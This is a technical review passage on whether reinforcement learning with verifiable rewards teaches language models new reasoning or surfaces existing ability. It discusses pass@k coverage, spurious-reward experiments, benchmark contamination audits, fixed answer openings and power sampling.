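Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found many tasks where this seems to happen. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic exercises. To measure the *causal importance* of a chain, they cut it off at successive points, made the model answer, and recorded how much the probability of its final answer changed. To measure *sufficiency*, they removed the answer from the chain and tested whether another model reached the same answer with and without seeing the question.

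During RL, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 18 points.

On the most difficult level of MATH, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. However, a chain can score well on both measures and still contain faulty reasoning. Yu and colleagues give an example from the end of this training. The model had to find the area of a region that is a square, but it described a triangle with the wrong corners and still got the correct area, 4.5. A fair comparison therefore has to check the trained model's solutions as strictly as the base model's.

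### Training on problems the model can already solve

A fall in pass@256 is a net figure, so it can hide problems the model has newly learned to solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that standard RLVR is bound to do badly on this measure. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, and that reflects its true success rate, its pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can make the answer more reliable, which improves pass@1, but it can't raise pass@256. Meanwhile, the updates concentrate probability on favoured solutions and may make others too rare to find. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this *overtraining*.

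In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the MATH training set for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also followed 976 test problems through training. The base model had solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and failed on the other 265. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By the end of training, it solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

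The 70 newly solved problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they look, because the trained model solved 43 of them exactly once and only 3 five times or more. If training left the success rate on a problem unchanged, a single correct answer across both rounds of 256 attempts would be equally likely to fall in either round. Five correct answers would all fall in the later round about 3% of the time, so about three in a hundred such problems would show this pattern by chance. The losses are harder to attribute to chance, because the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

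Chen and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the training. They updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO would not update the model on such groups, so they gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which makes those answers less probable and leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't sampled. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. When they trained only on problems with more initial successes, pass@256 tended to fall.

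They then built a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model usually solves. It also reduces the weight of correct answers. The table compares the method's pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm.

| Test | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
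| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The new method's pass@1 was 1 to 2.5 points below that of the best competing method on each test. On three of the tests it only matched the base model's coverage, and its gain on AIME 2025 was three problems out of 30, from a single training run. These results are good evidence that RL need not reduce coverage, but much weaker evidence that it adds any, because eight wrong answers don't show that the model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of getting eight wrong answers in a row.

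Other work also locates the damage in problems that the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that small groups of samples often contain none of the rare correct answers, so the model can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a correct one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise interprets a crossing as evidence of how training redistributes probability across problems, rather than of an absolute ceiling on the base model's capability. The two-problem example above shows this kind of redistribution.

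### Prompts, temperature and tools

Base models' performance depends on how they are prompted. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples to test both models under the same conditions, and the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers. A better prompt would probably help the base model most when it has few attempts, and just specifying the opening words of its answer can raise its pass@16. Prompt sensitivity therefore weakens the claim that RL greatly improves reasoning at k = 1, but it doesn't help explain why the base model outperforms the trained model at large k.

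The rule for finding the final answer in a response also affects scores. Chen and colleagues accepted a response if any of its boxed expressions matched the correct answer. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark and helped trained models too. Like Wu and colleagues, they suggest that part of the gain from RL comes from answer formatting.

Sampling both models at the same temperature could favour the base model at large k, because RL makes the trained model's answers less varied, so it gains less from repeated attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC 2023. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap.

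Letting a model use tools can matter far more than any of these settings. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k by also varying the number of tool-use turns a model is allowed. On one set of comparison questions, a base model with 64 attempts solved 6% with no tool-use turns and 84% with one. More turns did not always help, as pass@1 was 31.6% with two turns and 18.6% with five.

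### What success and failure establish

If a base model writes a sound solution to a problem it didn't see in training, it could solve that problem before RL, at least occasionally. Repeated sampling has shown this for many of the problems that RL-trained models solve. When the test questions were in the pretraining data, the base model may instead be recalling the answer. The method can also show that one model covers more problems than another under particular settings, if the difference is too large to be chance. It can't show that all RL has the same effect, and ProRL reports that much longer training on more varied tasks does extend coverage.

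Failure is harder to interpret than success because it only sets an upper limit on the model's success rate. That was true of the 8,192 failures discussed earlier, and for a run of 1,024 failures the limit is about 0.3%. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) makes the common inference that if a model consistently fails despite a vast number of attempts, the problem probably lies beyond its "intrinsic reasoning boundary". By that reasoning, a researcher who had tested the model above only without tools would have placed 94% of the comparison questions beyond its reach.

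Repeated sampling can still give a rough minimum for how much RL raised the success rate. If the base model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem and the trained model solves it in 90% of attempts, RL has probably raised the success rate at least 300-fold. The increase could be much larger, because the base model's rate could have been 0.2% or one in a billion.

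## Test questions seen in pretraining, and gains from wrong rewards

The possibility that base models recall test answers became a pressing concern in June 2025, when *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that RL could raise a model's mathematics score even if the reward was unrelated to the right answer.

Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Every run used the same questions, and only the rule for earning a reward changed. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

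| Reward | What earned it | Gain (points) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 | 63.2% |

The random reward also improved the model when only one answer in a thousand earned it, though the speed of improvement varied with the probability of reward. When no answer earned a reward, the model did not change.

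Most other models did not respond this way. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every non-random reward, including the incorrect one. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the format, random and incorrect rewards, but improved when rewarded for correct answers.

Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about mathematics, so the 21-point gain must come from something already in Qwen2.5-Math-7B or from how the researchers measured it. The result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning brings out what pretraining taught, at least in this one model. It does not show what was brought out, or whether correct rewards do anything more.

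### A habit of reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that training might have made more common. Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. The model wrote a program and then predicted its output. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short script, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13.

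Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score. Under the format and incorrect rewards, the share of answers with code reached about 90% within 15 updates. Under the random reward, it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that slower rise would have brought the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the random-reward gain.

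Experiments that changed how often the model used Python support part of this account. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4% with no training. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. A format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B once it excluded answers containing Python. Rewarding incorrect answers with the same exclusion still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before, though gains on harder tests shrank, so code can't be the only useful habit involved. With correct rewards, code became more common at first, then rarer as the model got better at reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was also learning something from the correct rewards.

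### How noise can push a model in one direction

Under random rewards, a token's advantage is positive as often as it is negative, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining net update to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much each batch of answers can change the model. With the common limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times.

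Outside those limits the pushes no longer cancel, because only downward pushes act above the upper limit and only upward ones act below the lower limit. A token with an old probability of 0.5 therefore tends to return to the range between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token that started at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. The token can still be pushed back up when it falls below its lower limit, but it never gets the matching downward correction, so on average it becomes more likely. Noise can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does with confidence.

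When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards gave no robust improvement over 650 updates. However, runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed and some improved by chance, which weakens the test. In the revised paper of February 2026, they still make clipping their main explanation and present the code habit as a case study. They add that the gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

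Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this mechanism. They derive bounds on the bias from clipping and conclude that this bias is not a meaningful learning signal. They find that clipping lowers the entropy of the model's outputs, but that lower entropy does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, which is unexpected given Shao and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes hurt performance, so whether random rewards help at all varies between laboratories.

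### A starting score that was too low

Much of the gain depends on the 49.4% baseline that Shao and colleagues used. Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with and without its *chat template* in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). A chat template is the fixed text that separates a user's question from the model's reply. Developers normally teach it to a model after pretraining, so it can be unfamiliar to a base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0% with it and 67.6% without. The version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored about the same either way (82.2% and 83.6%), and spurious rewards barely improved it.

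Against a baseline of 72.2%, the random-reward model's 70.8% is no gain. The incorrect reward adds about one point, and the correct reward adds about six points instead of 29. The comparison is rough because the two teams' scores with the template differ slightly, but it suggests that the random reward mostly helped the model cope with an awkward prompt.

Other prompt changes have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the original experiment, reports that replacing the default prompt with meaningless placeholder text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training.

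### The audit for memorised questions

The template explains the low starting score, but not how a base model could get 72% of MATH-500 right. The questions had been online for years, and Qwen2.5's pretraining text came largely from the internet. Wu and colleagues therefore cut off each question partway and had the model continue it. They recorded how often the model reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the full question.

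When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

One question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Wu and colleagues gave models only its opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, including the number 2^24, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B instead wrote a question about divisors.

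The rates of exact completion in this audit are more reliable than the rates of correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly when it had the full questions, so its 2.4% on partial questions is weak evidence about memory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of LiveMathBench with the full questions, so its answer rate had little room to fall. The two AIME years give a better comparison. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 4 of the 30 problems correctly whether it saw all of each question or only 40%. On AIME 2025, it answered 5 correctly with the full questions and none with 60% or less.

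The problem affects more than one model. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of MATH-500 questions exactly when given 60% of each question, and Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6%. Contamination also varies between tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 42% of the questions on AMC and 20% on AIME 2024, but only one of the 272 on Minerva.

However, a model can recall a question without recalling its answer. In the example above, Qwen2.5-7B restored the question and then wrote a valid argument, which it could have done by reasoning. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy on familiar benchmark questions with changed numbers, where a stored answer would be useless. When they retold the questions with a different story, the model stopped using code. It seems to have learned worked solutions to types of question as well as to particular questions.

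### Random rewards on arithmetic that no one had written before

To test spurious rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Each problem in their *RandomCalculation* set combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300.

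The answers often run to many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward that demanded an exact match. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and the true answer b,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. One problem has the answer 8586.00036544592. An answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, and an answer of 8500 earns about 0.495, because it loses the whole absolute part and almost none of the relative part.

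With this reward, the model improved steadily on both 5-step and 10-step problems. Its average reward rose above *Max@16*, the best reward among 16 answers from the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave unstable results. Gains on 5-step problems were marginal at most, and they faded on 10-step problems. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed.

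These results are evidence that correct rewards can do something that spurious ones can't, but they are weaker evidence for new reasoning. Sixteen samples are few next to the 128 or 1,024 that Yue and colleagues used, and the trained model may only carry out each step more accurately. Wu and colleagues describe the gain as a transfer of reliable single-step arithmetic to longer calculations, which fits the case where the base model has only the component skills. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own Max@16 even with correct rewards.

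Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500, rather than Qwen's general strength in mathematics. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It contains long decimals and no word problems, and the model is less confident on it. On 10-step problems, Wu and colleagues found that the model often gave the digits of its answers probabilities near 0.5, where random rewards have little effect. A model that had memorised no answers, but used helpful methods with high confidence on MATH-500, could show the same contrast between the two benchmarks.

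### Looking for the memories inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it was trained with incorrect rewards. The perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose, so the model became surer of the answers but worse at predicting the text around them. In Llama, both perplexities rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the split in Qwen as a sign that the model takes a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

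They then tried to locate the shortcut by copying the trained model's internal activity into the base model, one layer at a time. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20, especially their feed-forward blocks, the parts of a network that researchers associate with stored facts. On the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, the trained model scored 98% and the base model 78%. When they restored those blocks' original weights, the trained model's score fell to 86%, losing 12 of the 20 points that RL had added. The same change had no effect on LiveMathBench.

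Yan and colleagues also suppressed 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever a detector flagged a question as one the model had probably memorised. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before RL and right after it. It flagged none of the questions on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. With suppression, the model got 19 of the 128 questions wrong again.

This is reasonable evidence that some of the gain on MATH-500 comes from a pathway the model doesn't use on fresh questions. How much is unclear, since the suppression left 109 of the 128 answers intact. The classification is also circular, because it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which would also happen if RL had improved the model's reasoning. The base model's 78% on such questions suggests that it could already solve many of them under different settings.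 Yan and colleagues also treat Minerva as contaminated because its scores changed so much under spurious rewards, although Wu and colleagues' audit found almost no memorization of its questions.

Yan and colleagues found that scores on LiveMathBench, their clean control, improved slightly whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They think RL standardised the form of the solutions and drew out latent capabilities. These capabilities count as latent by the test of small intervention, because a reward that carries no information can bring out an answer but can't have taught it. Uncontaminated questions therefore also give the surfacing hypothesis some support, though the gain was small.

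### Which explanation fits best

Several of these explanations can be true together because they partly explain different things. Clipping and falling entropy could explain how a random reward changes a model at all, while the template, the code habit and memorised questions could explain why that change raised the score on MATH-500.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the template is the explanation with the most direct support, since removing it gives about the same score as training on random rewards. The forced opening gives causal support for the code habit, though the habit can't explain all of the gain. It seems close to certain that Qwen saw the MATH-500 questions in pretraining, but less certain that recall of stored answers produced most of the gain, because the model also succeeded with changed numbers and 109 answers survived suppression. The AIME results favor recall somewhat. Random and incorrect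 rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while the rewards other than ground truth changed AIME 2025 scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But each year has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to two or three problems.

The gains that Chen and colleagues found in Llama and QwQ are the main evidence that contamination can't fully explain the gains from wrong rewards. But they also measured mostly on MATH-500, where a model from any family could score higher by recovering the answer format.

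None of these accounts attributes the gains from random rewards to new reasoning. They differ on whether the rewards surfaced a skill or a memory, which matters a good deal for the surfacing hypothesis because it is about abilities rather than memorized answers. The result does not extend to RL in general, because correct rewards did better than random ones wherever the questions were new.

### How contamination misleads both sides

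Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the base model has memorised the answers to 40 of them and can't solve the rest. It recalls each memorised answer in 5% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2%. With 128 attempts per question, it answers almost all 40 correctly at least once, so its pass@128 is about 40%. RL then raises the recall rate to 90%, and pass@1 becomes 36%.

No reasoning took place before or after training, so these results can't show whether RL only sharpens existing reasoning or teaches new reasoning. The 40% is not evidence that the base model could already reason its way through those questions, nor is the rise from 2% to 36% evidence that RL taught it to.

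Several of the comparisons in the previous section used Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, where the audit found heavy contamination. The base models' pass@k at large k may therefore overstate what they can solve by reasoning. This would fit Wen and colleagues' finding that the trained model's lead in sound reasoning was clearer on AIME 2025. The crossing on Minerva is harder to attribute to contamination, because the audit found almost no recall of Minerva questions in any Qwen model it tested. However, it did not test the 32-billion-parameter model with the 9-point lead.

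### Controls for a sound study

A claim that RL taught a model to reason, or that it only surfaced an ability, needs most of the following:

- Test questions that the base model can't have seen, either because someone wrote them after its training data ended or because a program generated them. For older questions, the partial-prompt check gives a rough measure of the risk. Changing the numbers helps to separate a stored answer from a method.
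- A fair starting score. The researcher should try the base model with and without the chat template and with several prompts, and count the gain from the best result. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the starting scores in RL papers with official and standardised ones, argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which costs nothing.
- Runs with random and format-only rewards beside the run with correct ones. On MATH-500, the correct reward beat the random one by 7.7 points, which is a better estimate of what correctness added than the full 29.1.
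- More than one model family, including one with public pretraining data that researchers can search. Shao and colleagues found that RL on a single example, which added 26 points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often did nothing for other families. Claims based on very small updates, such as those of TinyLoRA, need the same check.
- Repeated runs with different random seeds, and tests large enough to show the effect. On a 30-problem AIME, one lucky answer is worth 3.3 points.

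## Getting reasoning from base models without training them

If RL mainly makes a model use abilities it already has, a method that needs less compute might get the same answers from the base model. Researchers have tried changing the start of the answer, the way they sample it, and the network's internal activity during generation, all without changing the weights. Most of these experiments test whether the base model can match an RL-trained one in a single attempt, which is stricter than checking whether a correct answer appears among hundreds of samples.

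The idea is older than RLVR. In 2022, researchers found that worked examples, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step", encouraged models to write out intermediate steps. In 2024, Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou got these steps without any instruction. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, starts a separate answer from each of several possible first tokens. According to Wang, Dravid and colleagues, this can uncover reasoning that doesn't appear when a program always picks the most likely token. The branching must be repeated for each problem, so Wang, Dravid and colleagues looked for a single opening that would work for all problems.

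### Two fixed tokens

When Olmo-3-7B answered MATH-500 questions unaided, 50% of its correct answers began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its wrong ones. (The full stop completes the last sentence of the prompt.) To test whether this opening affected accuracy, the researchers supplied it and let the model continue.

The researchers found candidate openings by beam search, which extends a text one token at a time and keeps only the most probable versions. Using 30 problems from the MATH training set, they kept 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was likely to write. The model then wrote 16 answers to each problem after each opening, and the researchers chose the opening that produced the most agreement among the final answers. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 bits if all 16 answers are the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two.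 For Olmo-3-7B, the average entropy was 1.46 bits with no fixed opening and 0.44 bits with the chosen one, a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay".

The search never uses the correct answers, so it could favour an opening that leads to consistent mistakes. In a wider test of 500 openings, though, the best one beat the chosen one by only 1.1 points. Choosing among 20 openings also provides less than five bits of information, and the same opening is used for every problem, so the choice can't contain the solutions. The table gives pass@1 in percent. Qwen3-14B's opening was the word "Alright" and a comma.

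| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With opening | After RL | Qwen3-14B | With opening | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
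| HumanEval (code) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

For Qwen, the opening gives about the same mathematics scores as RL but slightly lowers the score on code. For Olmo, it matches or beats RL on the easier mathematics tests and on code, but the RL version scores clearly higher on competition problems.

Olmo's starting scores were low because it often didn't try to work the problem out. More than half of its unaided answers to MATH-500 began with a single line break, and only 25% of those were correct. After the line break, the model often wrote "Answer" and a bare result, or "Problem" and a restatement of the question.

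### What RL does to the opening

Over 300 GRPO updates on MATH, the probability of the chosen opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues also gave the base and RL-trained models identical text and compared their next-token predictions. The predictions differed most at the first two positions of the answer and only slightly afterward.

An answer has thousands of tokens after its opening, so slight differences there could still add up. To check this, the researchers had one version of Olmo write the opening and the other continue it. The base model scored 41.7% on MATH-500 by itself and 77.7% when it continued an opening from the RL-trained model. The RL-trained model scored 75.1% by itself and 43.7% when it continued an opening from the base model. On this test, the opening accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two models'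 scores.

Two further experiments support this. In the first, the researchers edited one weight matrix in the last layer, without RL, so that the base model wrote the opening itself about 95% of the time. Its accuracy came close to the level it reached when the opening was supplied. In the second, they ran GRPO with the opening already in place. Before the first update, Olmo was as accurate as it was after about 100 updates of ordinary RL, and Qwen was as accurate as after about 50. Training beyond that point added little.

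The habit that RL instils can depend on the prompt's wording. The RL version of Olmo-3-7B scores 75.0% on MATH-500 with the prompt it trained on, but only 52.8% with a differently worded one. Supplying the opening with the second prompt raises the score to 77.5%.

### Longer answers

The "Okay" opening lengthens Olmo's answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, and longer reasoning often helps by itself. However, some other openings produced answers about twice as long as those after "Okay" and still scored below the unaided model. Ten openings made of randomly chosen tokens also lengthened the answers, and accuracy stayed between 27% and 47%.

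Wang and colleagues then cut all the answers off at the same length and graded them again. At cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more, answers with the opening did better than answers without it. They also tried using the extra computation for voting, which meant generating several answers without the opening and taking the most common one. Olmo-3-7B needed nine of these answers, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one answer with the opening.

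### Why "Okay" works

The word "Okay" doesn't explain how to solve a problem, but it begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training text. To test whether this association gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated 10 billion tokens of the mid-training on three versions of the same text. The first was the original. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. The third made the same replacement and also changed "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with each word placed after a full stop and a blank line.

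| Opening word | Original text | "Chicken" for "okay" | "Okay," for "Question:" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

When asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, the model trained on the original text continued "Chicken" with a puzzle about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it continued with a correct solution. With the last version of the text, "Okay" led the model to write a new question instead of solving the one given. The replacement also worked in a full mid-training run of 100 billion tokens, where "Chicken" reached 76.9%, versus 18.2% without the replacement.

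The opening "Okay" still helped after the researchers removed it from the mid-training text, probably because it had already helped before mid-training. But the probability that the model would start with it fell from 0.15 to about one in two million, so a base model may very rarely use a method that it can still carry out.

These edits are strong evidence that the opening works by association with particular training text. They also complicate the surfacing hypothesis, because part of what the opening brings out in Olmo is a style of reasoning it learned during mid-training from text written by other models. The base model had the ability before RL, but it may have acquired some of it through something close to distillation.

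The same account would explain why the method fails on some models. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored at most 2% with the prompt they used for Olmo. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already writes out solutions unaided, and the best opening raised its score by less than three points. The search for openings also has to be repeated for each model and prompt. Most of the positive results come from models whose training included synthetic reasoning traces, and the effect may be weaker in other models.

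### Reflection before RL

The opening also strongly affects how often a base model checks its work. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of Olmo-3-7B's answers after "Okay", but in only 5% of its answers after "To". A researcher who saw only the answers after "To" could easily conclude that the model had not yet learned to reflect.

DeepSeek-V3-Base also wrote reflective phrases before any RL. Liu and colleagues tested it because earlier studies had found such phrases in the base models behind open reproductions of R1-Zero but had not included DeepSeek-V3-Base. Counting these phrases can also miss self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which a model corrected itself in complex ways during training without ever announcing an "aha moment".

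### Sampling in proportion to a power of the probability

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed how the whole answer is sampled, whereas a fixed opening changes only its start. They reasoned that if RL only sharpens the base model's distribution, sampling from a sharpened version of that distribution should have a similar effect. Their target is the *power distribution*, in which an answer's probability is proportional to p^α, where p is its probability under the base model and α is greater than 1.

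Suppose a question has only three possible answers. Answer A begins with "First" and has a probability of 40%. Answers B and C both begin with "The" and have a probability of 30% each. With α = 4, A has a weight of 0.4^4 = 0.0256, and B and C have a weight of 0.3^4 = 0.0081 each. Dividing by the total, 0.0418, gives A a probability of 61% and B and C about 19% each.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it applies the power to the probability of each next token rather than of each whole answer. "The" starts with a probability of 60%, so at a temperature of 1/4 its weight is 0.6^4 = 0.1296, while the weight of "First" is 0.4^4 = 0.0256. A's probability falls to 16%, even though A is the most likely answer. Several less likely continuations together outweigh it, as they do when a model always takes the most likely token.

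A real question has far too many possible answers to add up their weights. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two weights. The program keeps a current answer, draws a new one, and switches to it with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)]),

where q is the chance of drawing that answer as a replacement. Including q corrects for the fact that some answers come up as replacements more often than others.

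Suppose the replacements in the example come straight from the base model, so q equals p. If the program holds B and draws A, the ratio is (0.4/0.3)^4 × (0.3/0.4), or 2.37, and the program always switches. If it holds A and draws B, the ratio is 0.42, and it switches 42% of the time. Over many rounds, the program holds A 61% of the time, which is A's probability under the power distribution.

For long answers, the program works in blocks of 192 tokens. It has the model write a block, then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the rewrite by the rule above. It repeats the rewriting step ten times before moving to the next block. The program never checks an answer or trains the model on one.

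Karan and Du compared the results with those of models trained on MATH with GRPO. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
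| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on programming, which was not part of the RL training. On MATH-500, its pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was above GRPO's at every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k. So it made single answers more reliable without the loss of coverage that often accompanies RL.

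Low temperature alone produces more than three-quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500, and power sampling adds six points. The base score of 49.6% is suspiciously close to the one Shao and colleagues measured with an unsuitable chat template. The same model reached 72.2% without the template in the contamination audit. The audit raises another problem, because models assign high probability to memorised text, and a method that seeks out likely answers should be good at retrieving it. This concern applies less to the results on HumanEval and GPQA, though both tests are also public.

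Karan and Du also report large gains for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but that model is instruction-tuned, not a base model. Outperforming their GRPO run on it is also little evidence about RL, because the run barely improved the model on MATH-500 (40.0% to 40.6%) and cut its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

The extra computation comes from rewriting. With N rewrites per block, block size B and an answer of T tokens, the program generates about N × T² / (4B) tokens, which is N × T / (4B) times the normal number. Karan and Du's settings (N = 10, T = 679 and B = 192) give a factor of 8.84. The approximation works best with many blocks. Here there are only four, and adding up their rewrites individually gives a factor of 13 or 14. The factor also grows with length, so by the same formula an answer of 6,790 tokens would take 88 times as much computation as usual. Karan and Du estimate that running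 the method on MATH-500 takes roughly as much computation as one pass of GRPO training over a dataset of the same size. However, power sampling needs the extra computation for every answer, while training is done only once.

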